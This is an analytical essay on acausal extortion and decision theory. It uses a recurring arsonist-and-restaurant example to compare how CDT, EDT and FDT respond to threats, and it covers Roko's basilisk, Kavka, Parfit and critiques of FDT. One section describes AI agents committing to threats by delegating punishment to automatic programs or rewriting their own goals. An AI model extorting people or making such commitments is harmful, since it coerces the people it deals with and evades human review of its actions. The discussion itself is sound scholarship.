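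*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces a 2014 statement in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-developed functional decision theory, made a similar point. As he understood it, two agents need very strong knowledge of each other to reach this sort of arrangement even when both want to, and nobody on Earth knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. The essay adds that vaguely imagining a future AI is quite different from simulating one in enough detail to make a specific deal with it. A commenter agreed that acausal extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs, but worried about what happens after AI is developed, when this argument would no longer apply.

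The owner may not need such a detailed model. She is better off complying once the chance of punishment is more than one in a thousand, and a rough picture of the future might justify that much belief. But her rough picture will be the same whether or not any actual machine has the policy she fears, so the machine has little reason to adopt it. She should allow for this when she estimates how likely the punishment is.

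### The target's estimate

If the owner can't model the threatener in detail, she can still consider the ways he might treat her. As before, c is what she loses by complying and h is the harm done by the punishment. Let p be the chance that he would punish her for refusing and spare her for complying, and let p′ be the chance of the reverse.

| What the threatener would do | Probability | Her loss if she complies | Her loss if she refuses |
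|---|---|---|---|
| Punish only refusers | p | c | h |
| Punish only compliers | p′ | c + h | 0 |
| Punish her either way | a | c + h | h |
| Punish her in neither case | the rest | c | 0 |

Complying costs her c + (p′ + a)h on average, and refusing costs her (p + a)h. The term ah appears in both and drops out, so she should comply only if:

(p − p′)h > c

For the owner, p − p′ has to be more than 0.1%. This assumes that p and p′ are fixed, but some decision theories hold that her policy affects whether anyone makes the threat.

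For p to be high, several things have to be true together:

- Somebody able to burn down her restaurant will come.
- If so, he will want what she has in mind, which is $1,000 in savings.
- If so, he will have based his policy on how he expects owners to respond to reasoning about him.
- If so, he will punish her for refusing and would have spared her for complying.

Suppose she gives each of these a probability of 10%, assuming the ones before it are true, and sets p′ to zero. Then p is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%. Complying saves her $100 on average and costs $1,000, so she should refuse. If she gives each of them 20%, p is 0.16%. Complying then saves her $1,600 on average, so she should comply.

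The break-even point is about 17.8% for each step. I doubt anybody could tell whether the right figure for a man who may never exist is 10% or 20%, yet her decision depends on it. It also depends on how many steps she divides the question into. With a fifth step at 20%, p falls to 0.032% and she should refuse again. That would be a mistake if the fifth step was nearly certain once the other four were true, and it is easy to make a frightening story look unlikely by dividing it into more steps than it needs.

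### Threateners with opposite demands

So far we have taken p′ as zero, but somebody might punish the owner for complying. Suppose the arsonist has a rival, who burns down the restaurants of people who saved money for him. If p is 0.16% and p′ is 0.1%, the difference is 0.06%. Complying then reduces her expected losses from fire by only $600, so she should keep her $1,000. The rival doesn't have to be as likely as the arsonist to change her decision. (If he threatened a different amount of harm, h′, she would have to compare ph − p′h′ with c.)

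This protection gets weaker as the harm grows. If both men could do $100 million of damage, complying would be worthwhile whenever p exceeded p′ by more than 0.001 percentage points. The rival's probability would have to be at least 0.159% for her to refuse, so the two threats would have to cancel almost exactly.

We can know something about what future threateners will want even if we can't predict their demands in detail. A common argument that opposing threats cancel relies on our knowing nothing, so that for any demand we can imagine, the opposite demand is just as likely. But the arsonist wants money, which is a common motive. The rival's motive depends on the arsonist's, since he has no reason to care about the savings unless he expects somebody else to collect them. That makes the rival less likely, at least at first sight.

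However, other agents may have a reason to punish compliance. Anyone harmed by extortion in general would want targets to stop giving in, because each concession encourages more threats. Critch thinks it is a mistake to focus on one distant agent at a time, and pictures a society of them with shared norms, which might include refusing certain kinds of trade. If such a society punished those who gave in to threats, p′ could be larger than p. Nobody knows whether this society exists or would punish compliance, so the sign of p − p′ is uncertain, which is a weaker conclusion than that the difference is zero.

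Demands can also compete without being opposites. Suppose the 0.16% is spread evenly over 100 possible men, each of whom wants the owner to hide $1,000 in a different place and would burn down her restaurant if she didn't. Hiding $1,000 in any one place saves her $16 on average, so she shouldn't hide it in any of them. If one of the men sent her a message, she would know which place to choose.

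## Whether the threatener would carry out the punishment

Suppose the man comes to town, checks the owner's books and finds that she saved nothing for him. He can spend $100 on petrol and burn down her restaurant, or he can drive on. Burning it down won't get him the $1,000, because she decided years ago not to save it.

The LessWrong wiki page on Roko's basilisk quotes Yudkowsky, who considers the threatener's lack of incentive to follow through the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk. A punishment can't cause anything that happened before it, so a threatener that follows causal decision theory would not carry it out, because doing so would use up resources and gain nothing.

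A threatener might still punish his target if he had bound himself to do so earlier, or had given the job to somebody else. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) notes that strategists had considered handing control of a punishment to people known to want to punish, or to machines that retaliate automatically. Kavka adds that a threatener can also leave the punishment to his future self, if he can change himself into someone who will want to carry it out.

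These methods work for a CDT threatener only if they cause the target to comply, so he has to use them before she chooses, and she has to find out. A threatener who doesn't exist yet can't do that, and by the time he exists, the owners have already chosen, so binding himself would gain him nothing. Someone alive today could build a machine to burn down restaurants ten years from now, but then the owners could hear about the machine, and the threat would be an ordinary one.

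He may also have a reputation to keep. If new restaurants open every year, burning down an old one may persuade their owners to save. A fire costs $100 and each owner who saves is worth $1,000 to him, so the fire pays for itself if it persuades more than 0.1 extra owners to save, on average. But this only works if the new owners learn about the fire and why he set it, and then the fire is a message to them. Reputation also gives him no reason to punish the last owner he will ever deal with.

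### A threatener that judges the whole policy

If the man is updateless, he follows the policy that looked best before he learned who had refused. There are 1,000 owners, and he expected 200 of them to save $1,000 each because of his policy. The policy of punishing the rest would bring in $200,000 and cost $80,000, for a profit of $120,000. When he reaches an owner who refused, he burns down her restaurant, although this fire gains him nothing. The updateless agent in Dai's example does the same thing when it pays Omega $100 after seeing the coin land on heads.

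An updateless threatener punishes refusals only if he expected enough owners to comply beforehand. Here, that means more than 9.1% of them, the threshold k / (g + k) from earlier. If he had expected less compliance, he wouldn't have adopted the policy of punishing refusers.

That threshold assumes that nobody would have saved without the policy. Let q₁ be the share of owners who save if he has the policy, and q₀ the share who save if he doesn't. He collects from the second group either way, so the policy is worth having only if:

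(q₁ − q₀) × g > (1 − q₁) × k

If 5% would have saved anyway, he needs 13.6% to save under the policy. If nobody can examine the threatener, the owners' picture of him is the same whether or not he adopts the policy, so q₁ equals q₀. The left side is then zero, and the policy loses money whenever anybody refuses, even if he is updateless.

The meaning of "beforehand" is also unclear for a machine built after the owners have chosen. If the machine already believed at the start that hardly anyone had saved, it never expected to gain from the policy, and it won't punish anyone. It would punish only if it judged its policy as though the owners' choices were still open, a point of view it may never have had.

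Yudkowsky doesn't think the obstacle he describes is decisive for every decision theory. He argues that if we formalise blackmail in the same way as the prisoner's dilemma, most challenges to the view that rational agents must defect also apply to the view that a threatener would never punish afterwards.

### The dispute about nuclear retaliation

Philosophers argued about the same problem during the Cold War. A nation that has suffered a nuclear attack can no longer prevent it, so it seems to have no reason to retaliate. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon 1996) describes a moral version of this argument, in which no truly moral agent could seriously intend to retaliate because retaliation would inflict great harm for no useful purpose.

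Kavka imagines a nation that can deter its rival only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. The nation therefore has conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, but it also has very strong reasons to intend to, since the intention will probably prevent the attack and so never be carried out.

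Kavka concludes that it can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out. This conflicts with the ordinary view that a man who plans a murder is about as bad as a murderer, even if his victim dies of a heart attack before he can act. Kavka replies that an intention to retaliate is unusual because it affects other people's behaviour whether or not anyone acts on it. A person can want to have this intention while strongly hoping never to carry it out.

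However, wanting the intention isn't enough to have it. If a rational and moral agent knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, she can't sincerely intend to. Kavka concludes that she might have to corrupt herself, for instance through re-education that makes her care more about revenge than about innocent lives. One objection is that bluffing would be easier and more likely to work. Kavka replies that she can bluff while she tries to change herself, and that even a small chance of success is worth having when the stakes are so high.

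The difficulty doesn't depend on morality. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), a billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account hours before you have to decide whether to drink. You needn't drink the toxin to keep the money. The contract rules out hypnosis and outside incentives, such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink.

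In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you are offered a million dollars if, tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You would happily be ill for a day for that much money. But by tomorrow afternoon it will already be settled whether you get the money, so drinking will only make you ill. Since you know this tonight, you can't intend to drink. Kavka argues that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. The arsonist has the same problem, because he has good reason to intend to burn down the restaurants of owners who refuse his demands, but no reason to do it once they have refused.

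### Gauthier's defence and Parfit's objection

David Gauthier argued in 1984 that carrying out the threat can be rational. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier reasoned that the intention to punish is rational because forming it serves the agent's interests, and that if the intention is rational, so is acting on it. On this view, the threatener has reason to punish because her policy could have succeeded only if she was willing to.

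In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) agreed with Gauthier that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Dworkin wrote that Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis, by contrast, thought whether to threaten and whether to retaliate were logically independent questions. Lewis also points out in *Devil's Bargains* that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical, because forming the intention to retaliate may be a mistake if it is too risky or unlikely to succeed.

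Gauthier replied to Lewis that anyone who accepts a policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that a policy of making threats doesn't require carrying them out. In his view, a threat works because of the threatener's intention or disposition, and any punishment that follows is an unwelcome side effect.

Parfit gives the example of a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees him take it and realises that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts does him no good, since the robber is already convinced. On Gauthier's view the burning is rational too, because it results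 from a disposition that benefits the man. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

His other example is about ignoring threats. Two people on a desert island can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threatener says he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die.

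Gauthier later revised his view, so that an agent needn't stick to a disposition once she knows that acquiring it has made her life go worse. Parfit replied that if the disposition had once saved the man's life, acquiring it would have made his life go better on the whole. The revised view would then still imply that he should keep the coconut and die, even if a rescue party had just landed on the beach. Parfit thinks Gauthier should ask instead whether the disposition benefits the man now. But that would undermine Gauthier's defence of keeping promises, because a promise-keeper may also do better by losing her disposition once the other side has done its part.

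These views disagree about what the arsonist should do after 200 owners have paid him. His policy has made him richer, even after the cost of all the petrol, so on Gauthier's first revision he should carry on and burn down the other 800 restaurants. If he considers only whether the policy benefits him from now on, he should stop.

Gauthier eventually gave up his defence of carrying out failed threats but continued to defend keeping one's word. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) describes a farmer whose crops ripen first and who wants a neighbour's help. She can get it only by sincerely assuring the neighbour that she will help in return. She is about to sell up and move to Florida, so her reputation doesn't matter to her. Once she has been helped, she can only lose by helping in return, but even if she does, she ends up better off than if she had harvested alone. By contrast, a threatener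 who punishes a refusal ends up worse off than if he had never made the threat, by $100 in the arsonist's case.

An updateless agent wouldn't accept this difference between assurances and threats. It compares the average results of its policies, so it can accept a loss in one case for the sake of gains in others. Gauthier's later view is more reassuring for a target, but she can rely on it only if the threatener reasons that way, because an irrational punishment would harm her just as much as a rational one.

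### Commitment at no cost

An FDT agent may not need any of Kavka's methods for binding itself. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, calls this "costless commitment" and illustrates it with Parfit's case of a driver who finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. The driver will take him to town only if he believes the hitchhiker will pay him $1,000 on arrival. In 70% of cases, the driver can tell whether the hitchhiker means to pay. The hitchhiker values being left in the desert at −$1,000,000.

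A CDT hitchhiker won't pay once he is in town, and he knows this in the desert. The driver leaves him there 70% of the time, for an average loss of $700,000. An FDT hitchhiker treats the driver's judgement as depending on the same decision procedure that determines whether he pays, so he pays, and his average loss is $300,700. The difference is $399,300, so the CDT hitchhiker should be willing to spend up to that much on a way of binding himself to pay. The FDT hitchhiker gets the same benefit without spending anything or needing a chance to bind himself beforehand.

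Topper also ran simulations in which agents with higher payoffs had more offspring. In a game equivalent to the hitchhiker problem, with a predictor that was right 99% of the time, FDT agents quickly took over a population that began evenly split between FDT and CDT. None of Topper's games involved a threat, so they don't show that selection would favour agents that punish.

The reasoning still applies to threats. Suppose an owner can tell 70% of the time whether the man would burn down her restaurant, and she pays if she thinks he would. A man who would do it collects $1,000 from 70% of owners and spends $100 burning down each of the other restaurants, for an average profit of $670 per owner. A man who wouldn't do it gets paid only by the 30% who misjudge him, for an average of $300. An FDT threatener would therefore punish owners who refuse, without having to commit himself beforehand.

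The second man is bluffing, which earns more if owners are poor judges of who would really punish them. If owners judge correctly with probability a, the man who would really punish earns more than the bluffer only when a is above (g + k) / (2g + k), which is 52.4% here. If owners always judge correctly, he collects $1,000 from each of them without ever having to light a fire, and the bluffer gets nothing.

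People may well do better than 52.4% when the threatener is in front of them. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) replaces Kavka's perfect scanner with a fallible lie detector. Wapner says current estimates put the accuracy of lie detection between 70% and 80%, but warns that it is hard to measure. At 75%, someone who lied about intending to drink the toxin would still win the million a quarter of the time.

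An accurate predictor also weakens Parfit's objection. The robber only had to see that the man was insane, so burning the manuscripts made no difference to him. But if the restaurant owner predicts what the threatener will do after a refusal, the threatener can't benefit from a disposition to burn down restaurants unless he would actually burn them down. Parfit could still call burning the restaurant irrational, as two-boxers say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, but that wouldn't stop an FDT threatener from doing it.

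None of this helps a man the owner can't examine, because nobody has predicted what his decision procedure will output. Even if he follows FDT, his best option is to take whatever money the frightened owners have saved and leave the other restaurants alone.

### Commitment devices for AI agents

Some of Kavka's methods would be easier for software than for people. An AI agent could hand the punishment to a separate program that runs automatically, or change its own code to make punishing one of its goals. Other agents might read the code, which would make the commitment believable and bluffing hard.

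*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists threats and extortion among the risks that come with AI agents' ability to commit themselves. It also lists mistaken commitments. If the arsonist left the job to a machine that checked only one bank account, the machine would burn down the restaurant even if the owner had saved the money in another account.

Hammond and colleagues suggest research into limiting the power to commit and keeping humans in the loop. If a person has to approve each punishment, she decides after the target has refused, when punishing no longer achieves anything, so she has good reason to say no. A target who expects this has less reason to comply. But the same person could stop an AI agent from keeping a promise once the other side had done its part, and Hammond and colleagues warn that agents who can't make credible commitments may miss out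 on deals that would benefit both sides.

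## Whether the target should give in

Suppose the restaurant owner thinks there is a 0.5% chance that a man will come in a few years, check her books and burn down her restaurant if she has saved nothing for him. Saving costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $5,000 on average, so if she follows causal decision theory (CDT), she saves the money.

Her refusal can cause the fire even though the man has sent her nothing and may not have been born yet, so CDT does not automatically protect her. The refusal leaves a gap in the books, and the man lights the fire when he sees it. She can argue that he would have little reason to light it by then, but that argument helps her only by lowering the 0.5%.

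An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) can ignore a threat from someone she can't affect. Suppose a civilization out of causal contact with her will hurt animals she cares about if it predicts that she will refuse to pay. Nothing she does changes its prediction, so she refuses however likely the punishment is. If the civilization punishes everyone it expects to refuse, she keeps her money and the animals suffer, much as a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem keeps the $1,000 and finds the other box empty. If it threatens only agents who would comply, it has no reason to threaten her. Agents that follow evidential, functional or updateless decision theory (EDT, FDT or UDT) are more vulnerable to such threats, because they take account of the link between their choice and the prediction.

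A CDT agent may also have a causal reason to comply if she might be a simulation, a possibility Neal raises about Newcomb's problem. Suppose a man runs a perfect simulation in which he hands a restaurant owner a demand for $1,000, and he hands the real owner the same demand only if the simulated one pays. The owner, simulated or real, cares only about the real restaurant. If she expects to pay, she could equally well be the simulated owner or the real one. Refusing would cost nothing if she is simulated and $1,000,000 if she is real, so she pays. If she expects to refuse, she can infer that she is simulated, because the real owner would never have received the demand. She therefore refuses, and the man leaves the real owner alone. So causal reasoning supports whichever choice she already expected to make.

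### A letter that only brings news

The best-known case against EDT, which Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail, involves a demand for money but no punishment. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. She then sends a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't. The message explains this rule.

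Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites. They call it XOR blackmail, after the term in logic for "exactly one of the two". Termites would cost her $1,000,000, and the sender of the letter asks for $1,000.

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Homeowner would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

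An EDT homeowner who has read the letter pays, because she compares the two cases in which the letter is sent. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000.

The rows give a different answer. Let q now be the chance that the house has termites, before any letter comes:

- policy of paying: average loss of q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000
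- policy of refusing: average loss of q × $1,000,000

Paying therefore costs (1 − q) × $1,000 more and prevents nothing. If 1% of houses have termites, a group of a thousand homeowners will have ten infested houses whether they would pay or refuse, but a group that would pay loses $990,000 in payments. With the original figures, the trading system loses $100.2 million on average if it would pay and $0.6 million if it would refuse.

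CDT and FDT agents both refuse, but for different reasons. Suppose a refuser who has termites is asked what would have happened if she had paid. A CDT agent would say that she would still have received the letter and had termites, which implies that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. An FDT agent would say that she would still have had termites but would never have received the letter.

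Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argue that EDT and CDT both face counterexamples and that FDT solves both sets. A defender of EDT can reply to this counterexample that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay end up $999,000 better off than those who refuse. One-boxers make the same kind of comparison when they point out that they end up richer than two-boxers. The defender can also argue that the trouble comes from updating on the letter, which an agent could avoid while still reasoning evidentially about whole policies. Before any letter arrives, an EDT homeowner can see that a policy of paying would cost her (1 − q) × $1,000 for nothing, and she would gladly bind herself to refuse.

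Ellery Eells's older defence of EDT works in the smoking lesion case but not here. It relies on the agent knowing her own inclinations so well that her act gives her no new information. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT homeowner pays the letter-writer even with perfect self-knowledge, because once she has the letter, paying is evidence that she has no termites, whatever she knows about herself.

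XOR blackmail isn't a threat in the sense used here, because the sender doesn't cause the termites and wouldn't harm anyone who refused. It does show that someone who wants money from an EDT agent doesn't need any power to hurt her, though he does have to send the letter. If he never wrote to anybody, paying would give her no evidence about termites, since payers and refusers have them equally often.

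EDT does better if the sender himself causes the damage. Suppose he puts termites in the houses of those he predicts will refuse to pay, then writes to every homeowner. The EDT agent pays and has no termites. The FDT agent also pays, because the prediction depends on her decision procedure and she would get the letter even if she refused. The CDT agent refuses because the termites are already either there or not, so she saves $1,000 but loses $1,000,000.

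### When the threatener picks people who pay

A threatener who chooses his targets, rather than writing to everybody, gives them a reason to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay.

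Like the trading system faced with the researcher's virus, a CDT agent pays once the program is running, and so does an EDT agent. Either would have paid for a chance to bind herself to refuse beforehand. FDT and UDT agents refuse even with the demand in hand, because the program almost never runs against agents who would refuse. (Yudkowsky and Soares actually prefer a version of FDT that chooses among policies, as UDT does, and think the difference matters only when several agents are involved.)

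A blackmailer who makes mistakes will sometimes run the program against a refuser. Suppose she wrongly takes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time and always threatens real payers. A payer loses $1,000 and a refuser loses $900 on average, so the FDT agent still refuses. At 0.11% the refuser would lose $1,100 on average, and the FDT agent would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this figure as 0.011%, which must be a slip, since 0.011% of $1,000,000 is only $110.)

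We can turn this into a general condition. As before, c is what complying costs the target and h is the harm from the punishment. We also need:

- t_R, the chance that the threatener threatens a target whose policy is to refuse
- t_C, the chance that he threatens a target whose policy is to comply

A refuser loses t_R × h on average and a complier loses t_C × c. Refusing is the better policy only if:

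t_R / t_C < c / h

In Mechanical Blackmail, c / h is 1/1,000, so refusing wins only if the blackmailer threatens compliers more than 1,000 times as often as refusers. If she misidentifies compliers and refusers with the same probability e, then t_R is e and t_C is 1 − e. Refusing then wins only if e / (1 − e) is below 1/1,000, so e must be below 1/1,001 and she must be right more than 99.9% of the time.

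The blackmailer gains $1,000 from a target who pays and loses $1,000,000 on one who refuses, so by the earlier threshold k / (g + k), she must be at least 99.9% sure of payment before a threat is worthwhile. Suppose half of all targets would pay. Then a target she expects to pay will do so with probability 1 − e, and threatening is worthwhile only if e is below 1/1,001. Refusal was the target's best policy below the same error rate, so a blackmailer too inaccurate for refusal to be best is also too inaccurate to profit from threats.

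Whether the target should give in depends on what the other targets do. Suppose 9,900 out of 10,000 would pay, and the blackmailer wrongly predicts what a target will do 5% of the time. She threatens 9,405 payers and 5 refusers, for a profit of $4,405,000. A refuser loses $50,000 on average and a payer loses $950, so an FDT agent should pay if it thinks the others will pay regardless of what it does. If all 10,000 targets share its decision procedure, it should refuse, because then they all refuse and the blackmailer has nobody worth threatening.

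It also depends on the punishment being expensive to carry out. The arsonist spends only $100 on a fire, so he makes money if more than 9.1% of the owners he threatens pay him. Suppose half of all owners would pay, and he predicts each owner's choice with 95% accuracy. Again a refuser loses $50,000 on average and a payer loses $950, so an FDT owner pays. If he were wrong more than 9.1% of the time, he would make the most by threatening everybody, and refusing would be even worse.

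If half the targets are willing to give in, k / g must be at least as large as h / c for refusing to be the best response to every threatener who could profit. Here k is the threatener's loss from punishing, g is the threatener's gain if the target gives in, h is the target's loss from being punished, and c is what the target gives up by giving in. When g equals c, punishing must harm the threatener at least as much as it harms the target. A blackmailer who would be ruined by carrying out the threat meets this condition, but most extortionists avoid being in that position.

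A responsive threatener threatens only targets he predicts will give in. Even a few unresponsive threateners can change whether the target should give in. Suppose 1 in 500 threateners would threaten anyone, and the other 499 are responsive and always predict correctly. If the target can't tell them apart, her chance of being threatened is 0.2% if she would refuse (t_R) and 100% if she would pay (t_C). For each threatener who considers her, she loses $2,000 on average by refusing and $1,000 by paying, so an FDT agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents "avoid giving other agents an incentive to extort them" is true for a small demand backed by a large harm only if nearly all threateners are responsive and very accurate.

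### When no demand arrives

A target who has to infer the threat is in a slightly different position, because she pays before she knows whether there is a threatener. Complying costs her c in every case. If we set aside threateners who punish compliance, she should refuse when t_R × h is less than c, or:

t_R < c / h

Here t_R is the chance that a man exists who would punish her for refusing, given that she is a refuser. Suppose t_R is 0.05% and t_C is 2%. If she could wait for a demand, a policy of refusing would cost her $500 on average, and a policy of paying would cost only $20. But she can't wait, so complying costs her the full $1,000 and refusing is better. An inferred threat is therefore easier to refuse than a spoken one of the same kind.

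EDT also agrees with FDT when there is no message. In Mechanical Blackmail, the EDT agent pays because she learns from the demand that the program is running, and her choice can't be evidence about something she already knows. The restaurant owner doesn't know whether anybody will come. If threateners are responsive, her refusal suggests that owners like her refuse, and that few people will find it worthwhile to threaten them. EDT agents treat Newcomb's opaque and transparent boxes differently for the same reason.

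A CDT owner treats the chance that a threatener exists as fixed, but her estimate of it depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to comply, she puts the chance near 2%, so refusing seems to cost $20,000 and she complies. If she expects to refuse, she puts it near 0.05%, so refusing seems to cost $500 and she refuses.

| Situation | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone comes later and can see what she did, but can't predict it | Complies if p × h > c | Complies if p × h > c | Complies if p × h > c |
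| Someone out of contact punishes everyone he expects to refuse | Refuses | Complies if he predicts well enough | Complies if he predicts well enough |
| XOR blackmail, after the letter | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Mechanical Blackmail, after the demand | Pays | Pays | Refuse if t_R / t_C < c / h |
| An inferred threat from a responsive threatener | May settle on either | Refuses if t_R < c / h | Refuse if t_R < c / h |

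In the top row, p is the chance that the man comes and would punish the owner for refusing, assuming that her choice isn't evidence of whether he exists. The four theories agree in this case, and her decision depends only on the size of p. This row is the most realistic one for a human target and a threatener who doesn't exist yet, so she may not need to settle the dispute between the theories.

### What counts as a prediction of the target

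An FDT agent refuses because the threatener's prediction depends on her decision procedure. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that most predictions don't depend on the subject's decision procedure. A predictor who had noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both could predict people's choices fairly well without modelling how they reason. On the natural reading of FDT, an agent treats this link between nationality and choice as a correlation, like the one in the smoking lesion problem, and behaves like a CDT agent.

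The arsonist who sorts owners into groups is a predictor of this kind. He would threaten an FDT owner whatever decision procedure she used, so her theory gives her no benefit and she pays him, just as a CDT owner would.

Abram Demski, a researcher who works on theories of this kind, replied to MacAskill that the link may be weak but still exist. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it affects how they choose. A Scot who read it and imagines choosing differently should imagine the other readers choosing differently too. That change may be too small to alter the prediction. Demski also thinks it is unclear whether one should want to take one box against such a weak predictor.

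MacAskill sees a further problem in borderline cases. Suppose a lesion both inclines people to take one box and causes the money to be in it. An FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose the lesion works through a person, who checks for it and fills the box if it is present. An FDT agent presumably takes one box. We could replace that person with a series of simpler and simpler mechanisms, and at some point a tiny change would reverse the agent's choice. Demski answers that every theory has sharp switches, since an agent who maximises expected value changes her act as soon as another option becomes even slightly better. This seems right, but the two options in Demski's case are almost equally good when the agent switches, whereas in MacAskill's series a great deal of money may depend on which side of the line a mechanism falls.

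There may also be no fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes the same thing as ours if the sign means the opposite there, and something different if the sign means the same, even though the physical device is identical in both cases. Whether a threatener's model of the owner contains her procedure might likewise depend on how we choose to read the model. Demski replies that anyone who thinks minds are computations needs facts of this kind anyway, for instance to say which systems are suffering.

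Wolfgang Schwarz raises a logical version of the worry in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If FDT in fact leads the target to refuse, then the supposition that it leads the target to pay is mathematically false. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including both that the blackmailer makes her threat and that she doesn't. FDT still lacks an account of such suppositions, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT is in a similar position in a deterministic world, where an agent can take only one action and has to imagine the others.

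### Whether refusers do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that its agents end up with more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom we compare. Among people who have received a blackmailer's demand, CDT agents do far better, because they pay a little and avoid ruin. FDT agents do better only if we also count the demands they never receive. Schwarz accepts that counting these can be fair, but an engineer who did so still wouldn't always build an FDT agent, because somebody might be punishing agents for using FDT.

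Yudkowsky and Soares try to exclude such cases by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on the decision theory it uses. But they can't define fairness precisely. One of their own examples is a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of a particular FDT agent would. The game responds only to behaviour, but that agent always loses. MacAskill thinks it is a weak argument to say that FDT wins in a class of problems nobody can define.

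Schwarz also describes a case in which an FDT agent does worse even though nobody sets out to punish her. She knows that having a child would make her miserable. Her father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had told people like them not to have children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist and be miserable, so she has the child. A CDT agent takes her existence as given, doesn't have the child, and has a better life. The FDT agent chooses misery to secure an existence she already has, much as she refuses in the blackmail case to prevent blackmail that has already happened.

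Both critics offer other ways to get the benefits of refusing. MacAskill proposes to apply CDT to dispositions as well as acts. If being the kind of person who refuses would cause threateners to leave the owner alone, she should become that kind of person. But if a threat comes anyway, the right act is to pay. Schwarz places FDT in a family of theories that go further and judge an act by whether agents who do well are disposed to perform it.

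Schwarz would change what the agent wants. Someone with a strong sense of pride would rather go down with her blackmailer than submit, so she can refuse without departing from CDT. Evolution may have protected people from blackmail in this way. But when the arsonist is certain to carry out his threat, the owner refuses only if defying him is worth more than $999,000 to her. If a threatener could do ten times the damage for the same $100, refusing him would take about ten times as much pride.

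### Refusing once the threat is real

If the predictor is perfect, a responsive threatener never threatens a refuser, so the refuser never has to act on her resolve. If the predictor is imperfect, a few refusers do receive threats, and the critics think FDT's advice to them is terrible.

In Schwarz's example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. You are certain that you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would have no value as a signal. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. He considers it irrelevant that refusers rarely get blackmailed, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

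Schwarz's blackmail case needs a more accurate predictor than it seems to. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1 and an FDT agent would lose the equivalent of $1,000,000 if ruined. She refuses only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million times. If he is wrong once in 10,000 times, refusing costs $100 on average and paying costs less than $1, so she pays. Schwarz can restore the disagreement in full by making the blackmailer more accurate.

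MacAskill describes a case called Bomb, in which the predictor is extremely accurate. You face two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you, and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right box. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns, because agents who do that almost never find a bomb there and so save $100.

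CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must also require paying, because of a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each option's payoff should choose the option with the highest one.

The payoffs in Bomb have the same form, although nobody makes a threat. Taking the right-hand box costs $100 and is like complying, while taking the left is like refusing. The ratio t_R / t_C is about one in a trillion trillion, so the condition for refusing holds unless burning to death is worse for you than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Anyone who thinks no sum could make up for burning to death can follow FDT and still take the right-hand box.

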